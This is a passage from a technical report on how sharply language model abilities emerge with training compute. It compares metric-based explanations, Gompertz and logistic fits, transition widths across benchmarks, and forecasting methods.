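| +4 OOMs | 99% | 94% | 88% |

On a test of 100 ten-token questions, the first two models would probably both score zero, even though the second is twice as likely to get any given token right. A plot that stopped at +2 OOMs would look much like the plots from 2022.

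A score that gives partial credit would reveal the early progress. Schaeffer and colleagues use token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Under the same assumptions it is roughly T(1 − p), so it falls steadily as p rises. They also attribute apparent jumps to tests with too few questions to detect low success rates, and to having too few large models.

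### The experiments on GPT-3, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to emerge suddenly as model size increased. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above zero. Within each task, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p to the power T predicts.

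This is good evidence that the small models had been making progress that exact match on a small test did not detect. It is weaker evidence about the width, because there were only four models and the last two are about 1.4 OOMs apart. Performance could climb steeply within that gap even if a line through the four points looks smooth.

Because the outputs of other model families weren't public, Schaeffer and colleagues analysed published BIG-Bench results for those models. Using the breakthroughness score, they found possible emergence on at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Jason Wei's hand-labelled list, emergence appeared on 4 of the 39, and two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. That percentage is harder to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks do, most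 emergent tasks will too, whatever causes emergence.

The breakthroughness score can also miss a jump. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which yields a breakthroughness score of only 8.5, below the threshold that Schaeffer and colleagues used. According to the same survey, jumps remain on several tasks whatever the metric, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation.

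In a last set of experiments, Schaeffer and colleagues created emergence on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported it:

- They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff jumped.
- They trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy rose smoothly for single images and seemed to emerge when a model had to get every image in a sequence right.
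- They repeated the second experiment with handwritten digits and a different kind of network, requiring up to five correct answers in a row.

The first experiment works differently from the other two. If all images have nearly the same error, nearly all of them cross the cutoff at once, so the transition can be arbitrarily narrow. Exact match multiplies probabilities together, which affects the width much less.

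### What exact match does to the transition width

The two derivations below are original to this report, as Schaeffer and colleagues did not calculate widths. Both assume that the tokens of an answer are independent and equally hard.

Take the logistic case first. Let p be logistic in log compute with slope k, so that ln(p/(1 − p)) = k(x − m). The exact-match score reaches 90% when p = 0.9^(1/T) and 10% when p = 0.1^(1/T). Subtracting the two positions gives

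$$\text{width} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\ln\frac{0.9^{1/T}}{1-0.9^{1/T}} - \ln\frac{0.1^{1/T}}{1-0.1^{1/T}}\right]$$

For T = 1, the width is 4.39/k. For a very long answer (large T), 0.9^(1/T) is close to 1 − 0.105/T and 0.1^(1/T) is close to 1 − 2.303/T, so T cancels and the width approaches ln(2.303/0.105)/k, or 3.08/k. Exact match can therefore narrow the transition by at most about 30%.

In the Gompertz case, an answer of T tokens multiplies the constant A by T. $C^{\alpha}$ has to grow by the same factor to keep the score unchanged, so the curve shifts by log₁₀(T)/α OOMs and its width stays at 1.34/α.

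The next table gives the results for both curves, with numbers in brackets for a single-token width of 4 OOMs.

| Tokens in the answer | Logistic: width | Logistic: shift of midpoint | Gompertz: width | Gompertz: shift of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.39/k (4.0) | 0 | 1.34/α (4.0) | 0 |
| 5 | 3.31/k (3.0) | 1.91/k (1.7) | 1.34/α (4.0) | 0.70/α (2.1) |
| 10 | 3.20/k (2.9) | 2.63/k (2.4) | 1.34/α (4.0) | 1.00/α (3.0) |

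The two models agree in the limit of long answers. A long answer is likely to be right only when p is close to 1, and there the error rate 1 − p of a logistic curve falls as a power of compute. The exact-match curve therefore approaches a Gompertz curve with α = k/ln 10, after which extra tokens shift it to higher compute without narrowing it further. Most of the 30% narrowing has occurred by the time answers are five tokens long.

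The scoring rule mostly changes where the transition happens. It can move the midpoint two or three OOMs higher in compute, beyond all but the largest model in a family, so that the smaller models appear to have learned nothing. But it can't narrow a 4-OOM transition to 1 OOM. If the exact-match curve is that narrow, single-token accuracy must have a narrow transition too.

Suppose each of GPT-3's answers to a three-digit sum consists of three independent digits, and accuracy on each digit follows a logistic curve. Scoring each digit separately instead of requiring an exact match then raises the upper limit on the width from 1.4 to 1.8 orders of magnitude for addition and from 1.0 to 1.2 for subtraction. If accuracy follows a Gompertz curve instead, the limits don't change. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that exact match hides early progress, but on these assumptions it seems to explain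 only a small part of how fast GPT-3 improved on short sums.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Schaeffer and colleagues say that the tokens aren't independent and that the approximation only has to reproduce the general shape. Dependence between tokens usually weakens the effect of exact-match scoring. In the extreme case where a model gets either every token right or every token wrong, the exact-match score equals the accuracy on a single token, so the scoring rule changes neither the midpoint nor the width.

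Unequal difficulty among the digits matters more. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) tested Llama 2 and Mistral models on multiplications such as 592 × 392. The models confidently predicted the correct first digit of the answer, 2, even though it isn't obvious from the problem. When some digits are much harder than others, the exact-match score follows the hardest digit, while average accuracy over the digits begins to rise as soon as accuracy on the easiest one does. If two digits each have a transition 2 OOMs wide, with midpoints 3 OOMs apart, the average takes about 4.3 OOMs to go from 10% to 90%, and the exact-match score takes about 2.0. The exact-match transition is less than half as wide as the average's, but no narrower than a single digit's.

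The number of tokens can also be hard to determine. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sums in which numbers of seven to nine digits took up three tokens each. If GPT-3 split numbers similarly, the answer to a three-digit sum was only one or two tokens long, and exact match mattered even less than in the calculation above. However, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds that some models process each digit position along a separate pathway even when several digits share a token, which supports treating the digits as separate steps.

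GPT-3's scores show that longer sums are harder for reasons other than scoring. Its accuracy of 80.4% on three-digit addition corresponds to 93% per digit. At the same accuracy per digit, it would have scored about 75% on four-digit sums and 70% on five-digit sums, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%, which correspond to about 71% and 62% per digit. Longer sums probably require a model to align more digits and carry more often, and the formula p^T with a fixed p doesn't account for that.

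The midpoint also depends on more than compute. *Evaluating Transformer Language Models on Arithmetic Operations Using Number Decomposition* (2023) trained GPT-2, a much smaller predecessor of GPT-3, on arithmetic problems with every number split into its digits. The model did very well on the four- and five-digit problems that GPT-3 had mostly failed. More recent general-purpose models don't need this special training. *Modular Arithmetic* tested four of them, and all scored at least 98.5% on simple additions and subtractions, though three have only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

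### Measuring very small success rates

Exact match can also reveal early progress if a model gets enough attempts. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a method they call PassUntil, in which a model answers the same question repeatedly until it has succeeded once or twice, with a limit of up to 100,000 attempts. They estimate the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts, so a first right answer on attempt 2,000 gives an estimate of 0.05%.

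They trained two series of seven models, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. By the 6ND estimate this range runs from 1.6 × 10¹⁷ to 7.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 3.7 OOMs. On three tasks, log(−log Q) was close to a straight line in the logarithm of model size, which is the Gompertz curve again. From the six smaller models, they predicted the success rate of the largest:

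| Task | Actual | Predicted by one curve for the whole test | Predicted by one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), first series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, second series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task in which a model names a film from a row of emojis, is a standard example of emergence. PassUntil showed steady improvement on the task at success rates that an ordinary test would record as zero.

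All of these scores are below the 10% mark, so the experiment covers only the start of the curve, before the transition. But Hu and colleagues also report the six smaller models' success rates on one easy programming problem: 0.4%, 5%, 35%, 36%, 57% and 80%. A Gompertz curve fitted to these rates gives a transition width of about 3.3 OOMs, and a logistic curve gives about 2.2. Even on a single question with an all-or-nothing score, the transition took more than a hundredfold increase in compute.

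On 5 of 8 BIG-Bench tasks that require copying an unusual pattern from the prompt, improvement sped up as the models grew instead of following the straight line. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. On these tasks, a Gompertz curve fitted to the smaller models would be too wide and would place the midpoint too late. Hu and colleagues also prove that scoring multi-step answers by exact match can't cause this acceleration. If each step follows its own Gompertz curve, the easy steps drive the early gains and the hardest step limits the later ones, so improvement slows down.

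Their preferred explanation is that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that one which improves quickly with scale takes over from a slower one. A curve based on two such mechanisms fitted the data well, but they call this test superficial because they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models. They used only 20 questions per task. The method also doesn't work yet on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses hide small improvements.

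### Thresholds in the pretraining loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found cases where emergence remained under a continuous score, contrary to Schaeffer and colleagues' prediction. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints about every 43 billion tokens on 12 benchmarks. They plotted performance against pretraining loss, the loss on the text a model learns from, rather than against compute. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well, and 28 smaller models trained from scratch followed the same pattern.

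On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Scores on these stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Du and colleagues therefore propose calling an ability emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

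To check whether the scoring rule was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability the models gave the right option had the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, improved before the threshold, but they show that this early improvement did not reflect knowledge. A model that always puts all its probability on option A averages a Brier score of 1.5 (lower is better), and one that gives each of four options 25% gets 0.75, though neither uses any knowledge of the questions. The score indicates knowledge only when it is below 0.75, a level the models reached at the same loss of about 2.2.

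Du and colleagues raise the same objection to a result of Schaeffer and colleagues, who found that jumps in the performance of Google's LaMDA models on four BIG-Bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues estimate that only the largest model did better than uniform guessing on those tasks, but this estimate depends on a guess about how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the score.

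The finding seriously challenges the claim that continuous scores always remove emergence, but it is weaker evidence about arithmetic because Du and colleagues did not rescore the two versions of GSM8K. Of the four benchmarks, only these two use exact match on open answers. Those answers can be several tokens long, so the scoring rule could still partly explain the thresholds on both versions.

A loss threshold marks where the score leaves chance, not the width of the transition, and in these experiments the score rose gradually after that point. The sharp corner may not need a special explanation, because a Gompertz curve also rises quickly from its floor. Plotted against training compute, the three models' scores did not fall on one curve for most of the benchmarks, so a single loss threshold corresponds to different amounts of compute in different models.

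In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that a single-token score can jump. They tracked the probability of one correct token as small models trained, for example on a task that required repeating an earlier sequence. The probability stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart for most of the run, so any such jump after step 10,000 took less than 0.05 OOMs of compute. Exact match can't be the cause, because the measure was continuous and covered only one token. But this is one question in one training run, and the timing of the jump varied with the random seed, so an average over many runs would rise more gradually. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* likewise finds that small addition models trained from different seeds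 still split into two groups under a continuous score.

### When exact match is the score that matters

A smooth score is useful for forecasting only if it is informative about the result people care about. If the right answer to a sum is 7,512, then 7,513 and 1,512 both have one wrong digit and the same edit distance when each digit is a token, although the first is off by 1 and the second by 6,000. Even the first would be a mistake in a bank transfer, and a password or a program that has to pass every test must also be exactly right. Hu and colleagues raise this objection to Schaeffer and colleagues, arguing that a different metric doesn't explain why success on the original one rises so fast. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is also about what a score means for real mastery of a task.

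Partial credit is the better measure when a nearly right answer is nearly as useful, as with a translation that has one clumsy word. It can also serve as an early signal when only exact matches count, as long as the forecaster converts it to an exact-match rate. A developer who sees accuracy per token rise from 50% to 75% can work out that ten-token answers will be right about 6% of the time, and about 35% of the time once accuracy per token reaches 90%. This conversion assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, so it needs checking against some directly measured success rates. Schaeffer and colleagues similarly advise using continuous metrics for forecasting, or else using enough test data to measure low accuracy.

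Sometimes the length of the task is what matters. Fogelson and colleagues compare two software engineers who use AI systems. One checks the code every few hours and wants fewer errors in each stretch of work, so the relevant score has a ceiling at 100%. The other wants the system to work for as long as possible at a tolerable error rate. In the Gompertz model, the longest answer a model can produce at a fixed success rate grows in proportion to $C^{\alpha}$. This length has no ceiling and therefore no transition width, even though it is derived from the same per-token accuracy as the score.

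## Twelve benchmarks trained under one recipe

When neighbouring models are one or two OOMs apart, most of a transition can fall in the gap between them. Researchers can see more of it by training many closely spaced models on the same data with the same method and testing them all on the same benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues at Apple did this in 2025. Their fitted curves put the typical transition at about 7 OOMs of training compute, far wider than it appears in the 2022 plots, though much of that width lies beyond the largest model they trained.

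### The training runs

All the models are transformers of the same design. They range from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters, and their training compute ranges from 9.0 × 10¹⁷ to 3.8 × 10²² FLOP, or 4.6 OOMs. The training text is 75% web pages, 15% code and 10% mathematics from the OpenMathReasoning dataset. For the main results, Krajewski and colleagues used about 20 training tokens per parameter, close to the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had found to be the best use of compute. Over most of the range, neighbouring runs at this ratio are less than 0.1 OOMs apart in compute, compared with 1.13 OOMs for the last step in the GPT-3 family.

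Six of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice, and the other six require the model to produce the answer itself. The fitted law is the Gompertz curve, $-\ln Q = A/C^{\alpha}$. For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Q is accuracy normalised against a floor. On five of them, the floor comes from the scores of tiny models, which got 30.4% on SciQ and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, two sets of science questions on which guessing gives about 25%. WinoGrande has the usual guessing floor of 50%, and the open-answer benchmarks have a floor of zero.

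### How well the law predicts larger models

To test the law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to runs between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. They left out scores less than 5 points above the floor, where noise would have disturbed the fit. The predictions missed by 2.0 points of raw accuracy on average, with errors ranging from 0.5 points on SciQ to 5.6 points on the math word problems of GSM8K.

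A more flexible curve with six coefficients, called a broken neural scaling law, had an average error of 2.5 points. The Gompertz curve's average error was slightly lower, but each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks. The Gompertz curve held up better when the cutoff between the runs used for fitting and the runs used for testing changed, but a forecast became reliable only once the fit included enough compute, and that amount differed from task to task.

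These forecasts are good, but they extrapolate by only a factor of 6.7 in compute (0.83 OOMs), less than a quarter of the width of the narrowest transition among the twelve benchmarks.

### From coefficients to widths

Krajewski and colleagues list the two coefficients for each benchmark but do not calculate widths. The list also appears to contain a labelling error. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the right ending for a passage, it gives A as 0.7504 and α as 13.3945. With these values, A/C^α would be around 10⁻²⁶⁸ at 10²⁰ FLOP, so every model in the study would score 100%. They would all still score 100% if the two numbers were swapped.

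The numbers make sense if the column headed A contains $e^{-\alpha}$ and the column headed alpha contains ln A. There is a plausible way for this to happen. Taking logarithms turns the law into a straight line:

$$\ln(-\ln Q) = \ln A - \alpha \ln C$$

Here the intercept is ln A and the slope is −α, so a program should exponentiate the intercept to recover A. If it used the slope as the intercept, it would print exactly these two columns.

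Other results in the paper support this reading. Dividing the average absolute error on a benchmark by the average relative error gives roughly the accuracy of the held-out models. The reinterpreted coefficients give an accuracy at 2 × 10²² FLOP that is within 5 points of this estimate on all twelve benchmarks. On GSM8K, for example, they give 55%, compared with 58% from the errors.

A separate fit gives a tighter check. Krajewski and colleagues also trained models at other ratios of tokens to parameters and fitted

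$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. At a fixed ratio, both N and D grow with the square root of compute, so α should be between a/2 and b/2. For HellaSwag, these limits are 0.36 and 0.22, and the reinterpreted α is 0.29. The other benchmarks agree too, except that ARC-Easy is outside its limits by less than 0.004. The reading is still an inference, which the fitting code that the team released could confirm or refute.

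HellaSwag can serve as the worked example. The exponent is α = −ln 0.7504 = 0.287, and A is $e^{13.3945}$, or about 656,000. Solving the law for compute puts the two marks at

$$C_{10\%} = \left(\frac{656{,}000}{2.303}\right)^{1/0.287} \approx 10^{19.0} \qquad C_{90\%} = \left(\frac{656{,}000}{0.105}\right)^{1/0.287} \approx 10^{23.7}$$

The transition is therefore 4.7 OOMs wide, a factor of about 46,000 in compute. The shortcut 1.34/α gives the same width. With a floor of 25.2%, the marks correspond to raw scores of 32.7% and 92.5%.

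The table below shows the results of the same calculation for all twelve benchmarks. The last column is the fitted curve's normalised accuracy for the largest model, at 3.8 × 10²² FLOP (about 10^22.6).

| Benchmark | Task | α | 10% mark (FLOP) | 90% mark (FLOP) | Width (OOMs) | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 0.373 | 10^20.7 | 10^24.3 | 3.6 | 62% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing an ending | 0.287 | 10^19.0 | 10^23.7 | 4.7 | 81% |
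| SciQ | Science questions | 0.266 | 10^16.8 | 10^21.9 | 5.0 | 93% |
| WinoGrande | Common sense | 0.226 | 10^20.1 | 10^26.0 | 5.9 | 54% |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.207 | 10^20.1 | 10^26.6 | 6.5 | 49% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 0.186 | 10^20.2 | 10^27.3 | 7.2 | 44% |
| ARC-Easy | Easier school science | 0.184 | 10^18.1 | 10^25.4 | 7.3 | 71% |
| LAMBADA | Last word of a passage | 0.182 | 10^17.1 | 10^24.4 | 7.4 | 80% |
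| HumanEval | Programming | 0.175 | 10^20.1 | 10^27.8 | 7.6 | 42% |
| PIQA | Everyday physics | 0.154 | 10^17.7 | 10^26.4 | 8.7 | 66% |
| LBPP | Harder programming | 0.138 | 10^22.2 | 10^31.9 | 9.7 | 13% |
| WebQS | Factual questions | 0.129 | 10^20.7 | 10^31.0 | 10.4 | 27% |

The median transition is 7.2 OOMs wide. Nine of the twelve are narrower than the 8.7 OOMs implied by the loss on web text, so accuracy on most of these tasks improves faster than general text prediction would suggest. All twelve are much wider than GPT-3's transition on three-digit sums, which was at most about 1.5 OOMs.

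A benchmark can be harder without being wider. ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge have nearly the same width, but scores on ARC-Challenge, the harder set, start to rise at about 100 times more training compute.

The two Chinchilla models in Wei and colleagues' MMLU comparison are 1.82 OOMs of training compute apart. On the fitted GSM8K curve, an increase of that size can take a model from 1% to 38%. The Apple runs are dense enough to place about twenty models within such a gap.

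### How much of each width is extrapolated

The runs don't include both the 10% and the 90% marks on any of the twelve benchmarks. SciQ is closest to completion, with the largest model past the 90% mark, but its 10% mark is at less compute than the smallest run used. On HellaSwag, the runs include the 10% mark but stop before the 90% mark. The runs cover less than half of the transition on six benchmarks, and barely 4% of it on LBPP.

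The widths at the bottom of the table are the least reliable. They imply that a model would need more than 10³¹ FLOP to reach 90% on WebQS or LBPP, hundreds of millions of times the compute of the largest run. More likely, the curve has the wrong shape or ceiling in a region with no data. For instance, if faulty answer keys keep the true ceiling below 100%, the last part of the climb is shorter than the curve suggests.

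The data provide little information about where accuracy levels off. The six-coefficient curve levels off at 59% on ARC-Challenge, only about 3 points above its value for the largest model. It levels off at 57% on HumanEval and at an impossible 152% on GSM8K. The Gompertz curve levels off at 100% on all three benchmarks, yet the two curves were about equally accurate on the held-out models.

The estimates of 3.6 OOMs for GSM8K and 4.7 for HellaSwag are more reliable, because the runs on these benchmarks cover at least half of the climb, including its steepest part. GSM8K's 5.6-point forecasting error also looks less serious in terms of compute. The curve rises about 28 points per OOM near the held-out models, so the error is equivalent to misjudging their compute by 0.2 OOMs.

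All of these widths apply to models that grow in parameters and training text together. Extending the training of a single model gives a different curve, because the term $A/N^a$ stops shrinking. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the fit by Krajewski and colleagues implies that normalised accuracy on HellaSwag can never exceed about 87%, however long the training. The run would never reach the 90% mark, so it would have no transition width by the definition used here. This is another reason widths from checkpoints may not match widths from finished models. The two-term fit predicted held-out runs, including every model trained at the highest ratio of 160 tokens per parameter, with an average error of 1.8 points.

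### More attempts, narrower transition

On the two programming benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues also measured the chance that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q, that chance is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

This way of scoring can narrow a transition much more than exact match can. With ten attempts, a model needs a success rate of 1.0% per attempt to reach the 10% mark and 20.6% to reach the 90% mark. If q follows a Gompertz curve, the width falls from 1.34/α to 0.46/α. For HumanEval, it falls from 7.6 OOMs to 2.6.

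The calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard, which exaggerates the effect. Ten attempts help a lot on a problem the model solves 10% of the time, but hardly at all on one it almost never solves. The measured effect is in the same direction. Additional attempts reduced −ln Q by a larger factor in models trained with more compute, so the score rises more steeply with compute when a model has more attempts. A formula with this interaction predicted held-out HumanEval results with an average error of 2.8 points.

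The number of attempts is therefore worth checking before comparing widths. A developer who gives a model ten attempts and keeps any program that passes may see a much sharper improvement than one who accepts only the first attempt, even with identical models.

### What changes when the training data change

A controlled set of runs removes differences between developers but ties the results to one choice of data. To test how much the data matters, Krajewski and colleagues trained another 44 models on C4, a collection of web text, using the same design and 20 tokens per parameter. Training compute ranged from 10¹⁸ to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

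On eight of the benchmarks, the C4 models scored more than 10 points above chance, and the Gompertz curve again fitted well. The general form of the law is therefore not specific to the first data mixture. The paper plots the new fits without listing their coefficients, which leaves too little information to tell how much the eight widths changed.

On code and mathematics tasks, by contrast, the C4 models stayed at chance throughout. For models trained on the original mixture, the fitted GSM8K curve passes 10% at 10^20.7 FLOP and reaches about 39% by 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Removing code and mathematics from the training data therefore raised the compute needed to reach 10% on GSM8K by more than an order of magnitude, possibly much more.

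GSM8K's width of 3.6 OOMs, the narrowest in the table, was measured on models whose training text is one-tenth mathematics, so every tenfold increase in training text also brings ten times as much mathematics. The width could be quite different for models that learn mathematics only from ordinary web pages. A developer can also shift the whole transition by changing the data, without using more compute.

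Small models can help choose between datasets before a large run. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used a public collection of models trained on 25 different datasets to predict which dataset would give a model with 1 billion parameters the best average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. They measured how well small models predicted the text of worked solutions, and this ordered more than 85% of the dataset pairs correctly using models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. The benchmark scores of these small models were too close to chance to do this. To do as well with benchmark scores, a developer would need models trained with more than a tenth of the large model's compute.

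### Predicting accuracy by way of loss

Before the Apple results, developers usually forecast a benchmark score in two steps, first predicting a loss from compute and then predicting accuracy from the loss. Meta used this method to forecast Llama 3's score on ARC-Challenge. In Krajewski and colleagues' outline, the first step relates training compute to the normalised negative log-probability of the correct answer, and the second uses an S-curve to convert this into accuracy.

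Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed the approach further in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. A ladder is a series of small models, trained with little compute, that are used to forecast the performance of one large model. The method uses the log-probability of the correct option, so it suits multiple-choice tests in which the model ranks a fixed set of answers. Krajewski and colleagues point out that it is not obvious which loss to use when a program has to pass tests or an open answer is scored by exact match.

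The two steps are useful because loss often improves while accuracy is still at chance. Small models can therefore contribute to the first step even if their accuracy scores are useless. The second step still needs some models above chance to show how accuracy depends on loss.

Two-step prediction also leads to a transition width. Suppose the loss on a task falls as $L = E + BC^{-\gamma}$, where E is the part that no amount of compute removes. If L₁₀ and L₉₀ are the losses at which accuracy reaches the 10% and 90% marks, then

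$$\text{width} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_{10}\frac{L_{10}-E}{L_{90}-E}$$

The Gompertz derivation is the special case in which the ratio inside the logarithm is 21.9. In the two-step method, the data determine this ratio. If γ is 0.2 and the reducible loss only has to fall from 1.0 to 0.2, the ratio is 5 and the transition is 3.5 OOMs wide. A Gompertz curve with the same exponent has a transition 6.7 OOMs wide.

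The method's weak point is its estimate of E, because a small error there in the first step causes a large one in the second, especially near the ceiling, where little reducible loss is left. In this invented example, raising E by 0.1 while keeping L₁₀ and L₉₀ the same would widen the transition to 4.8 OOMs, and lowering it by 0.1 would narrow it to 2.8.

Krajewski and colleagues tested two versions of the method on their own models, one with a straight line in the second step and one with a logistic curve. As before, they fitted everything to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the larger ones:

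| Method | Average error on larger models | Variance explained in the runs used for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz curve in compute | 1.5 points | 98.6% |
| Six-coefficient curve in compute | 2.0 points | 99.3% |
| Two steps, straight line | 4.4 points | 94.3% |
| Two steps, logistic | 4.7 points | 97.4% |

The direct forecasts had less than half the error of the two-step forecasts. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up over the two steps, and note that the two-step fits often looked better on the training runs. They give ARC-Challenge as an example, but the averages in the table show that both two-step versions also fitted the smaller runs less well than the direct version did. Part of the problem may therefore be that these particular two-step formulas were a poor match for the data.

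The comparison also appears to cover only five multiple-choice tests (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag), although it is described as an average over all benchmarks. The averages for the two direct methods exactly match their averages over these five. Most of the models were already well above chance on these tests, so the comparison is a poor test of two-step prediction's main advantage, which is that it can use models still at chance.

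OpenAI had made a direct forecast before GPT-4 finished training, which it described in a 2023 technical report. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate on HumanEval from models with up to a thousand times less compute. That is 3 OOMs, a much longer extrapolation than in the Apple tests. The average followed a smooth trend, but performance on individual problems sometimes got worse as models grew.

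### Replacing loss with a better signal

Within the Apple runs, the choice of loss for the second step made little difference. Loss on C4 explained more than 99% of the variance in ARC-Easy accuracy, about as much as the probability that a model gave to the right answers, as one would expect if a single recipe makes everything improve together. The relationship is much weaker across recipes. When Patel and colleagues ranked 18 reasoning models from six families by loss on general web text, the rank correlation with accuracy on difficult benchmarks was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

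Their alternative starts with a worked solution, written by a human expert or a stronger model. The candidate model reads the solution, and at each token they record how well it predicts the next one. They use measures such as whether the correct token was among the model's five most likely choices, and give some tokens, such as rare ones, more weight. Ten measures and eight ways of weighting the tokens make 80 proxy metrics. The model doesn't have to solve the problem or generate any text, so even one that always fails can get an informative score. On the 18 reasoning models, a weighted combination of these metrics raised the rank correlation to 0.81 on tasks that weren't used to choose the combination's weights.

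Patel and colleagues tested the metrics as forecasts on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from the first 80,000 training steps to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times further into training. The average error was 2.4 points with a proxy metric, 5.9 with loss on web text and 5.5 with a logistic curve in the logarithm of training steps.

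The average hides large differences between tasks. The proxy was the most accurate of the three methods on only five of the ten benchmarks. On HellaSwag, it was off by 0.3 points, while the other methods were off by about 10 points. On ARC-Easy, the proxy was off by 4.9 points and loss was off by 0.1. On OpenBookQA, the proxy was off by 6.9 points, while the logistic curve was almost exactly right. Because there was only one model and one final score per benchmark, some of these results may be luck. Patel and colleagues note that no single metric works best everywhere and that they had not tested whether the trends hold across model sizes.

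An 18-fold increase in training is 1.3 orders of magnitude, about a third of the narrowest transition in the Apple runs. The ten benchmarks in this forecast were also all multiple-choice and didn't require long reasoning, so the method remains untested at predicting a late rise on a hard task from models that still fail it completely.

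## Benchmarks taken apart question by question

Each width from the Apple runs describes an average over many questions. Such an average, like one over BIG-Bench tasks, can climb gradually even if the model goes abruptly from wrong to right on each question (or "item", in testing terms). A wide benchmark curve could therefore reflect either slow improvement on every item or sudden jumps on individual items at different amounts of compute.

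### How item width and difficulty add up

Suppose that every item on a benchmark follows an S-curve of the same shape, and that only the midpoints differ. Any curve that rises from 0 to 1 can double as a cumulative probability distribution. The benchmark curve is then the distribution of a sum, namely an item's midpoint plus a random offset drawn from the item's own curve. If the two are independent, their variances add:

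$$\sigma_{\text{benchmark}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{midpoints}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{item}}^2$$

A logistic item curve of width w has a standard deviation, σ_item, of 0.41w. If the item midpoints are normally distributed and their spread is wide compared with the item curves, the benchmark's width is about 2.56 times σ_benchmark.

If each item turns over within 1 OOM and the items' midpoints have a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 0.41²) = 1.56 OOMs, and the benchmark is 4.0 OOMs wide. If every item turned over instantly, the benchmark would still be 3.8 OOMs wide. The table gives the benchmark width for other combinations, with all values in OOMs.

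| Standard deviation of midpoints | Items that flip instantly | Items 1 OOM wide | Items 3 OOMs wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.9 |

On a benchmark of varied difficulty, the overall curve gives almost no information about how sharp an item is. Even if a researcher knew that the item midpoints had a standard deviation of exactly 1.5 OOMs, a measured overall width of 4.0 OOMs ± 10% would be consistent with items of any width from zero to about 2 OOMs.

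The benchmark's curve sets an upper limit on how much the typical question's training compute must grow to go from chance to saturation, since the typical question can't span more orders of magnitude (OOMs) than the whole benchmark. GSM8K's span of 3.6 OOMs is consistent with equally hard questions that each take 3.6 OOMs, or with questions that each switch from chance to saturation at a single level of compute, where those levels have a standard deviation of 1.4 OOMs.

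### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that the sharp version is the true one. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of discrete units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most useful quanta first, and the frequency with which text calls on the k-th quantum follows a power law:

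$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

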